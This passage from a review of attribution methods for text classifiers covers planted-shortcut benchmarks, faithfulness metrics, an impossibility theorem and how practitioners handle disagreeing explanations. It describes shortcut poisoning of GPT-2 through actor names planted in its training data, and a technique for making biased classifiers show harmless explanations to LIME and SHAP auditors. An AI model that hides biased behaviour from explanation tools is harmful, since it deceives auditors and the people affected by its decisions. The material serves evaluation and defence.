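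| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT | Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BiLSTM | Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| BiLSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| BiLSTM | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| BiLSTM | Gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The gradient norm is nearly perfect on BERT and the worst of the four on the BiLSTM, while gradient × input does much better on the BiLSTM than on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. That could explain why the gradient norm does better on BERT, but not why gradient × input does so much worse there. LIME is the only method that averages about 0.75 or more in every case, but it uses 3,000 masked copies of each text.

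A method that finds single tokens may miss pairs. On the BiLSTM's IMDb predictions, gradient × input has a precision of 1.00 for single tokens but 0.35 for tokens in context. The gradient norm has a precision of about 0.5 for pairs on the BiLSTM, so it typically finds one planted token and misses the other. In the toxicity comments with the token-in-context rule, a user would have to read down to rank 26, on average, to find both tokens.

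In models trained on random labels, the plain gradient often favored certain positions. On BERT, however, the gradient norm almost always finds tokens inserted at random positions, so this bias doesn't seem to keep it from detecting a strong signal.

### The settings matter as much as the method

Anyone using a gradient method must choose how to combine a token's derivatives into a single score. On BERT's SST-2 predictions, taking the norm gives a precision of 0.99 for single tokens, while averaging gives 0.41 to 0.43, probably because positive and negative derivatives cancel out. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used averages, found planted tokens only 12 to 13% of the time.

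For Integrated Gradients, the baseline matters most. On IMDb with BERT and the single-token rule, precision is 0.99 with mask tokens as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding. On the toxicity comments, with mask tokens as the baseline, explaining probabilities instead of logits lowers precision from 0.69 to about 0.28. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 makes little difference.

With the zero baseline, Integrated Gradients has exactly the same precision as gradient × input, to two decimals, in all nine of BERT's tests. A likely reason is that BERT rescales its embeddings to a standard size before using them. If so, multiplying them all by the same number $\alpha$ doesn't change the output, and the gradients along the path are

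$$\nabla f(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla f(x)$$

Every step then ranks the tokens in the same order as the gradient at the input, so adding more steps can't improve the ranking. Almost all of the change in output happens next to the zero baseline, where evenly spaced steps miss it.

LIME's performance depends on how many altered copies of the text it uses and how it masks words. On the toxicity comments with the single-token rule, its precision on BERT rises from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000. Replacing words with the unknown-word marker usually works better than replacing them with BERT's mask token, and deleting them is worse on average than either.

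### How much a planted token can settle

Under the single-token rule, it is hard to defend the methods' disagreement by saying that each measures something different. Deleting the planted token removes the only reliable evidence for the label, and a Shapley value should give that token most of the credit. Gradient × input may rank the token low and still be correct as a slope, but a developer looking for shortcuts needs a method that finds the token.

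The test can therefore identify the best method for a stated purpose. Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm to BERT users who want to know whether a simple combination of tokens could determine the label, but they don't extend the advice to other models.

The planted tokens also leave the correct ranking of most words unknown. Two methods can both have a precision of 1 and still order the other words of a review very differently. The test can't show which method ranks those words better, or which of two planted tokens should come first. Each result comes from a single training run, and every task is two-label classification of English text.

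Real shortcuts are rarely as reliable as the planted ones. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a milder shortcut for GPT-2, a decoder-only model. They put one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, in only 0.3% of the training data. Replacing the original name with the "negative" actor's lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and using the "positive" actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. The model therefore relied heavily, but not completely, on the names.

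Eshuijs and colleagues then traced how the names affected the output by replacing the internal values that GPT-2 computed for a planted name with those for a random name, one component at a time. A few attention heads in the later layers had the largest direct effect. Restoring the planted name's values only along the path from the first layer to those heads reproduced more than half of the name's effect on accuracy. This evidence about how the model used the name doesn't depend on any of the attribution methods under test.

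They built an attribution method around these heads and report that it detects shortcuts effectively. But they designed it after studying the same kind of shortcut, so it may not work as well on other kinds.

### Known answers in larger language models

The same idea works without planted tokens if only one part of a prompt can settle the answer. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave language models a series of examples and a question. Suppose the examples turn "aa" into "aaaa" and "hh" into "hhhh". The rule could be to double the letters or to add two. An example that turns "vvv" into "vvvvv" rules out doubling, so the model should answer "iii" when asked about "i". A good attribution method should give a high score to the "vvv" example.

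Ye and colleagues created 360 questions for each task and tested six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on the tasks and excluded wrong answers. For most methods, they scored each example in the prompt by adding up its token scores. For erasure, a form of leave-one-out, they removed the whole example at once. A method succeeded if it ranked the deciding example in its top two, because finding the rule requires comparing that example with at least one other. In a prompt with ten examples, random choice would succeed 20% of the time.

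Erasure generally did best, partly because of the test's design, in which removing the deciding example makes the rule ambiguous. The gradient norm often beat both Integrated Gradients and attention weights. No method was reliable across all tasks and models, and gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models. Some methods often failed even when the model only had to look up a value next to its key in the prompt.

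A vague standard is unlikely to explain these failures, since the correct answer changes if the deciding example changes. But the test covers whole examples, so it gives no correct ranking of the tokens within them.

### How few words an editor has to change

For most real texts, the correct attribution is unknown. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) instead measured how useful an attribution is for changing a model's prediction. They masked the 10% of tokens that a method ranked highest and had a second language model fill the gaps to make the text fit a different label. If the prediction didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. A method counts as more faithful if it changes the prediction with fewer masked tokens.

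The editor keeps the text natural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an edited text as unusual if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. For an off-the-shelf version of Gemma-2b trained to follow instructions, over 97% of SST-2 texts were unusual after unknown-word markers replaced the important words. At most 11% were unusual after the editors filled the gaps. For a version fine-tuned on each task, fewer than 3% were unusual with any kind of replacement.

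The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked, combining the results for three editors. Texts whose prediction never changed count as 50%.

| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDb, fine-tuned | AG News, fine-tuned | SST-2, off-the-shelf | IMDb, off-the-shelf | AG News, off-the-shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Erasure | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
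| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random order | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

On the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm does best on both sentiment datasets, and erasure does best on news topics. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP do no better than random order on any of the three datasets. On the off-the-shelf model, the best method beats random order by only about 4 points on the sentiment datasets, compared with about 12 on the fine-tuned model, and no method reliably beats random order on news topics.

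The poor result for Integrated Gradients may be due more to its settings than to the method. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used five steps, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and a baseline of zeros, which also did badly on BERT.

The test also suits the gradient norm, which measures sensitivity, because the editor succeeds by finding words whose replacement changes the output. A word that contributed a lot to the original prediction may not be the easiest to replace. Still, the gradient norm did better than Integrated Gradients in this test, on Ye and colleagues' prompts, and on BERT's planted tokens, and not all of these tests involve replacing words.

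### When the replacement changes the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether the evaluation of a method depends on how words are replaced. They kept the top 20% of tokens, either deleted the rest or replaced them with passages from other texts, and measured how much of the prediction remained. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.78 for the full text, 0.50 for an empty one and 0.72 for the selected tokens. The selection preserves $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50) = 0.79$ of the signal.

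Basu and Chakraborty compared each method's selection with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the method's selection beats, so a method no better than chance should score about 50%. They applied this test to attention and gradient attributions for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

On e-SNLI, the attention win rate for Llama 3.2 was 86.4% with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. The gradient win rate barely changed, at 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with replacement. A researcher would conclude that attention was slightly better than gradients after deleting words, but far worse, and no better than random tokens, after replacing them. On whole IMDb reviews, however, the attention win rate for the same model was higher with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%).

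Most of the gaps Basu and Chakraborty found were smaller than the 8 to 44 percentage points they emphasize. Across 21 comparisons of attention on short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points. For Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, the two results were 77.3% and 77.5%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence.

They also describe nearly a third of the English results with deletion as worse than random, because 18 of 56 win rates are below 50%. Most are only slightly below, and just two are under 40%, so many could be due to chance. Gradients account for 14 of the 18. This doesn't contradict the gradient norm's good results with an editor, because ICE measures whether the selected tokens are enough by themselves to support the prediction, not whether changing them would change it.

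Deletion tests cannot yet settle which method is best, because their results also depend on how many words remain. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* examines an earlier metric that removes words at random, with probabilities set by their attribution scores, so methods with higher average scores keep more words. On IMDb with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 8 to 21 for the established methods, and scored better than all of them on preserving the prediction. After the paper corrected for this difference, random scores had the lowest average result, but no method was clearly best at identifying words that preserve the prediction. Most of the established methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained.

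### What a theorem rules out

A common mathematical argument for Integrated Gradients and SHAP is completeness, which guarantees that the scores account for the whole change in output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness doesn't make the scores informative about how the model would respond to a change in the input.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem has two further conditions:

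- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest.
- The set of possible models includes functions that behave in any given way near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet this condition when the behavior near the input is itself piecewise linear.

Suppose a user wants to know whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output, and decides from the attribution alone. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right among all the models where the output rises, and sensitivity is the lowest chance among those where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

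$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Complete and linear attributions can't guarantee better answers than guessing about whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. A coin flip is right with probability 0.5 in either case, and always answering "falls" is right whenever the output falls and wrong whenever it rises. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to a feature at all.

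A single feature is enough to show why. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $3x - 2x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $\max(x,\,1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. For an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the models $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$ therefore get the same score, although slightly increasing $x$ raises the first output and lowers the second. The models $x$ and $\max(x, 1-x)$ are identical for every input above 0.5, but their scores are 1 and 0. The plain gradient gives the right direction for all three models.

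Han and colleagues had already shown that any linear explanation of a nonlinear model fails for some inputs. Here it can fail for the input the user wants to understand.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to small changes in embeddings, because embeddings are continuous. It doesn't directly cover deleting a word, because a word is either present or absent. The film-review classifier with the redundant words "superb" and "excellent" shows that a similar problem can occur with deletions. The classifier and its retrained linear version have the same Shapley values for the full review, but deleting "excellent" lowers only the linear version's score. A user therefore can't predict from the Shapley values alone whether deleting the word will change the score.

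Bilodeau and colleagues show that satisfying completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do, doesn't guarantee reliable answers about the model's behavior. Sarpong and Commey cite this theorem for a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) treats the result as the unsurprising fact that linear models can't capture highly nonlinear ones. But the proof needs only two linear pieces outside the region of interest, and $\max(x, 1-x)$ is a simple function. *Sum-of-Parts* also presents its own impossibility result for simple functions with correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

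A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers the worst case over all possible models, and training may rarely produce the troublesome ones. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a simple family of models, $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, with a suitable baseline, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models.

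In experiments with trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the experiments used text, so they don't show how often the problem affects language models.

The theorem doesn't rule out methods designed for a specific question. For small enough changes, the plain gradient can always distinguish a feature that affects the output from one that hardly does. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output either stays at zero as a feature varies over a distance $\delta$, or reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere. If the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit, $n$ random trials detect the effect with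 probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five trials give a 92% chance of detection and no false alarms. Testing ten features together with similar settings takes roughly 20,000 runs to get the chance of detection above 90%, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A developer who wants to know whether one sentence changes a label needs only two runs, one with the sentence and one without it.

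## What practitioners do, and could do, when explanations disagree

No attribution method has proved right for every purpose, so anyone who runs two on the same prediction may have to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists how they make that choice, first in interviews and then in an online study.

### How data scientists choose

The 25 data scientists in the interviews worked for technology and financial companies in the United States, and all regularly used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients. Twenty-two of them (88%) said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often run into disagreement.

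Practitioners typically look at the top five to ten features and say two methods disagree if those features differ. Most also compare the direction of each top feature's influence (76%) and the order of the top features (72%), and 64% compare particular pairs of features, such as whether salary matters more than credit score in a loan decision. One participant described two explanations of a denied loan, one in which bankruptcy counted toward the denial and one in which it counted against it. The participant would trust the prediction only if bankruptcy counted toward the denial.

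The online study had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. They saw explanations of a neural network trained on data from COMPAS, commercial software that judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Each of five prompts showed how two methods scored the same seven facts about a defendant, such as age, race and number of earlier crimes. In 68% of cases, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, for each pair of methods the researchers had picked the defendant whose two explanations correlated best, so the methods would usually disagree more than this.

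When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends" instead of choosing a method. The most common reasons for a choice were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). The instructions introduced Integrated Gradients as a method that satisfies two axioms, which may have influenced some answers. Of the reasons participants gave for choosing it, 86% were that its paper was better.

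These preferences don't carry over to text. Krishna and colleagues could compute exact Shapley values for the COMPAS data because its seven features have only 128 subsets. A 44-word news sentence has about 18 trillion subsets, so for news text they estimated the values from 500 samples. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's tests on Gemma, KernelSHAP was usually no better than ordering the words at random.

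The often-quoted figure of 86% without a principled way to resolve disagreements is based on only 14 people. Of the 25 participants, 19 answered questions about their own work, and 14 of those had noticed disagreements. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules, such as preferring a well-documented package, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The 86% combines the first two groups, which make up 12 of the 14. Even if the 14 were a random sample of practitioners, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. Only six of the 19 used explanations for text.

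In the abstract of their 2022 preprint, Krishna and colleagues say that there don't seem to be any principled, well-established approaches to resolving disagreements between explanations. In the 2024 journal version, they make the milder claim that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

### Choosing the explanation that makes sense

An invented classifier shows what can go wrong when people choose by intuition. It scores the review "a dull and unwatchable but short film" with the formula

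$$f = 0.4\,s - 2.05\,u - 1.75\,d + 1.7\,ud$$

where $s$, $u$ and $d$ equal 1 if "short", "unwatchable" and "dull" are present. The full review scores −1.7, which is clearly negative. The table compares Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zeros, and a version of LIME that gives weight only to the full review and copies with one word missing.

| Method | unwatchable | dull | short |
|---|---|---|---|
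| Integrated Gradients | −1.2 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| LIME | −0.35 | −0.05 | 0.4 |

Deleting "short" changes the score more than deleting either of the other words, so LIME's result is correct for single deletions. Most people would still choose Integrated Gradients, because "short" looks like a strange top word for a hostile review.

Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition about the task, possibly together with diagnostic tests. By itself, the human check measures plausibility. People would probably have rejected LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier, which highlighted "Posting" and "Host", although it may well have exposed a real flaw.

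Using more methods can make a reviewer less likely to notice a problem if the reviewer keeps only the most sensible-looking explanation. Suppose a classifier relies on an irrelevant word, and each method independently ranks that word first 70% of the time. A reviewer who uses one method will see the problem 70% of the time. A reviewer who compares two methods and keeps the more sensible list will see it only when both rank the word first, which happens 49% of the time, or 34% with three methods. If the reviewer instead investigates every strange word that any method ranks first, the chance of finding the problem rises to 91% with two methods and 97% with three, but false alarms also become more common.

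Human judgment is more useful once other evidence has shown that the model uses a word, because a domain expert can then say whether it should. One participant in the COMPAS study remarked that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. Anyone who rejected that explanation because it looked wrong might have missed the bias.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for examining conflicting explanations without immediately choosing one. The interface shows TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for decision trees), KernelSHAP and LIME side by side, along with rules extracted from the model. Users look for contradictions and compare them with what they know about the subject. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions, but the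 one without a background in explanation methods had more trouble linking the rules to the scores.

XALIGN works with tabular data, and because it averages scores across many cases, it doesn't resolve a conflict over a single prediction. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues also leave users to judge agreement by eye. That would be risky with text, where heat maps can make nearly unrelated rankings look alike.

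### Favorite methods and cherry-picking

A data scientist who picks the method after seeing the explanations can abuse the disagreement by choosing the most convenient result. Always using the same method prevents this, though that method may be poor.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, consider organizations that have to explain decisions to the people affected. They cite a distinction by Bordt and colleagues between cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own company's model, and adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining why it denied a loan. Having several explanations can help the developers, who have no reason to fool themselves. The bank may prefer an explanation that hides discrimination. Such an explanation can be technically correct and still keep the applicant from contesting the decision.

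Goethals and colleagues applied ten algorithms to Australian credit data, each searching for changes to a rejected application that would reverse the decision. One algorithm changed only the applicant's other investments, another changed only the bank account, and a third changed all 14 features, including the applicant's sex. A bank that could choose among these explanations could include or leave out almost any feature. The explanations list changes rather than scores, but Goethals and colleagues argue that attribution methods create the same opportunity.

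The organization can also get a different explanation without switching methods, by changing the number of masked copies that LIME uses or how quickly their weights fall off, or by running LIME again. Suppose a filter flags a post partly because it mentions a religious group, and LIME puts the group's name in its top five words in 80% of runs. If the organization runs LIME ten times, the chance of getting at least one explanation without the name is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%.

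Fixing the method, settings and random seed before looking at any explanation would prevent this. The reporting checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose covers most of the necessary details, including the output explained, the unit of text, the baseline, the number of samples and the seeds. An outside auditor could then repeat the calculation.

An organization that controls the model can still manipulate its explanations, even if the explanation method is fixed. Slack and colleagues, as Goethals and colleagues recount, modified biased classifiers so that LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations while the predictions stayed biased. The attack exploits the unusual inputs that these methods create. A text classifier could learn to recognize masked text and give unbiased predictions only on that text. An auditor could test for this by replacing a sensitive word with a natural alternative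 in ordinary sentences and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Choosing by a faithfulness score

Two of the 14 respondents suggested choosing the explanation with the better faithfulness score. This is more principled than relying on intuition, but the scores can disagree too. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that a method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines the same problem for tabular classification.

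Infidelity, a measure proposed by Yeh and colleagues, shows why. For word deletions, it compares the change an attribution predicts with the actual change:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_{-S})\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $S$ is a randomly chosen set of words to delete, $x_{-S}$ is the text without them, and lower infidelity is better. For the review of the dull film, LIME has an infidelity of 0 when words are deleted one at a time and 0.96 when they are deleted two at a time. Integrated Gradients has 0.48 in both cases, so the ranking of the two methods reverses.

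Users can choose a method by its infidelity only after deciding which deletions matter. Infidelity is then a reasonable way to compare attributions, because it tests the predictions the user wants to rely on. A developer should choose the deletions before seeing the scores, since choosing the measure afterward would bring back cherry-picking.

### Combining the explanations

Averaging works well when several explanations estimate the same quantity with independent errors. For example, the average of ten LIME runs with different random seeds estimates the same quantity as a single run, but with about a third of the sampling error.

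Averaging different methods is harder to justify. By absolute score, Integrated Gradients ranks the words of the film review "unwatchable", "dull", "short", while LIME ranks them "short", "unwatchable", "dull". Averaging the ranks gives "unwatchable" (1.5), "short" (2), "dull" (2.5), an order that neither method produced. This order doesn't show what deleting a single word does or how the score is divided between the words, and a user who wanted either would be better off with the original method.

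Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, use a more elaborate procedure on tabular data. They combine LIME, SHAP and Anchors, a method that finds simple rules sufficient to keep a prediction the same. The procedure has three steps:

1. Score each explanation for faithfulness, stability and complexity.
2. Turn those scores into one weight per method. One technique, TOPSIS, gives more weight to methods that are close to the best score on each measure and far from the worst.
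3. Combine the rankings, giving methods with higher weights more influence.

With $w_i$ for the weight of method $i$ and $R_{ij}$ for the rank it gives feature $j$, the combined score in the weighted-sum version is, apart from a rescaling,

$$A_j = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{R_{ij}^2}$$

With equal weights, the film review again gets the ranking "unwatchable", "short", "dull". Weighting LIME at 0.6 and Integrated Gradients at 0.4 gives LIME's ranking instead, so a fairly small difference in the weights can change the result.

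Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight ways of setting the weights and three ways of combining the rankings, using random forests on five datasets. They report that the combined explanations were robust across the three measures and that TOPSIS with a weighted sum worked best. Their main criterion for success was only that the combined explanation should not be the worst on any measure. An average of good and bad explanations could meet this criterion without being more faithful than the best one.

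Their complexity measure also has a weakness. For $d$ features with ranks $R_1, \dots, R_d$, it is

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{R_i}\Big)\,\log(d+1)\,\big(1 + 0.5\,\text{std}(R)\big)$$

The measure cannot distinguish between explanations that have no tied features, because each one uses the ranks 1 to $d$ exactly once and so gets the same value.

Anyone who combines methods also has to decide which ones to include. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP perform nearly the same calculation, so including both would in effect count it twice and move the combined ranking toward their rankings, whether or not those were correct.

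### Checking a disagreement before acting on it

Sarpong and Commey propose investigating a disagreement in four steps, which the film review can illustrate. Suppose a developer first runs Integrated Gradients and LIME with their default settings. Integrated Gradients explains the logit for "positive" and gives −0.9 to "dull", −0.6 to "un", −0.35 to "watch" and −0.25 to "able". LIME explains the probability of "negative" and scores whole words. It ranks "unwatchable" above "dull", whereas Integrated Gradients gives its largest score, by magnitude, to the token "dull".

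The developer sets both methods to explain the same output, the logit for "positive", and compares whole words by adding up the scores for the three pieces of "unwatchable". The total is −1.2, so both methods now rank "unwatchable" above "dull", which removes that part of the disagreement. Adding up the scores makes sense for Integrated Gradients because its scores divide up a total. For leave-one-out, the developer would have to delete all three pieces at once, because deleting "un" alone leaves the word "watchable".

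A developer comparing attribution methods should use the same baseline and represent missing words the same way in each. For example, if Integrated Gradients starts from padding tokens and LIME replaces words with an unknown-word marker, the developer should use the same replacement for both. The developer should also avoid comparing a method that inserts a fixed marker with one that averages over likely replacement words, because the two can score related words very differently.

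*Approximation error.* For Integrated Gradients, the developer checks that the scores add up to the change in output and that more steps don't change them. For LIME, the developer uses more copies and compares runs with different seeds. If LIME's own runs disagree, its correlation with other methods will be too low. A standard correction, which assumes that the errors are independent, is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{r_{aa}\,r_{bb}}}$$

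where $r_{ab}$ is the Pearson correlation between the methods, and $r_{aa}$ and $r_{bb}$ are the correlations between repeated runs of each. Suppose that on a long review LIME correlates at 0.64 with itself and at 0.40 with Integrated Gradients, which involves no random sampling. The corrected correlation is $0.40/\sqrt{0.64 \times 1} = 0.50$. Noise explains some of the disagreement in this case but leaves most of it.

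*A substantive disagreement.* In the short review, one difference remains after these checks. LIME ranks "short" first and Integrated Gradients ranks it last. Sarpong and Commey's protocol would stop at reporting a real disagreement, but a few deletions can show the cause. Removing "unwatchable" raises the score by 0.35, removing "dull" raises it by 0.05, and removing both raises it by 2.1. Either negative word alone has nearly the same effect as both together, as with "superb" and "excellent" in the earlier example.

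The developer can then choose a method based on its purpose. LIME is better for estimating the effect of cutting one word, and Integrated Gradients is better for seeing which words made the review negative.

### Models that select their evidence first

Practitioners can also use a select-then-predict model, which makes its evidence explicit. One component chooses a few words or sentences from the text, and a second component predicts the label from that selection alone. The selection is the explanation, so practitioners don't need an attribution method to find out which words the second component received.

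This guarantee has limits. The selector reads the whole text, so changing an unselected word can change the selection and, through it, the label. The selector and predictor could even learn a code, such as keeping a comma from every negative review and a full stop from every positive one. The predictor would then be accurate, but its explanation would be useless to a reader. The selection also doesn't rank the words it contains, and attribution methods applied to the predictor to rank them could disagree again.

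This approach also has practical drawbacks. The predictor receives less of the text, which can lower accuracy, especially when the evidence is spread over many sentences. Each word must be either kept or dropped, which makes training harder than for an ordinary classifier. Like training for agreement, this approach produces a new model, so it can't explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

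### Starting from the question

In the COMPAS study, one participant said that the choice between two methods depended on whether they wanted to compare the defendant with a baseline or understand the model's immediate local behavior. That is a better starting point than the popularity of a method. For text, a user could proceed as follows:

1. State the question as a change to the text and an output to watch. "Why did the filter flag this post?" is too vague. "Which sentences would have to go for the post to pass?" can be tested.
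2. If there are few possible changes, try them all. A post with 12 sentences has 12 single deletions and 66 pairs, so 79 runs, including one for the original, cover them all.
3. If there are too many, choose the attribution method whose definition is closest to the question. Fix its settings before looking at the results.
4. Test the method on the model in use. Planted shortcuts can show whether it finds a known cause. Another test, from Adebayo and colleagues, replaces the model's parameters with random values. If the attribution barely changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can pass this test and still be uninformative.
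5. Repeat the calculation with more samples or steps, and confirm the top words by editing the text.

The table applies this to some typical needs.

| User's question | What to run | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentences would have to go for a flagged post to pass? | Delete sentences one at a time and in pairs | Rewrite them naturally and run the filter again |
| Does the classifier treat one name differently from others? | Swap the name in many texts; no attribution needed | Repeat with other names |
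| Could a single token be deciding the label? | Gradient norm for BERT, or LIME with enough copies | Replace the highest-scored tokens |
| How much did each word add compared with a blank text? | Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, with the baseline stated | Check the total and use more samples or steps |
| Which source sentence led to an invented fact in a summary? | An attribution that holds the summary fixed and credits only the source | Delete the sentence and measure the probability of the same summary |

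A moderator handling an appeal can start by testing sentences rather than words, because a 200-word post has 19,900 pairs of words and most of the edited texts would be ungrammatical. The moderator can then test phrases within the sentences that matter. If no single sentence or pair of sentences changes the decision, the evidence is probably spread through the post, and the moderator will have to read all of it.
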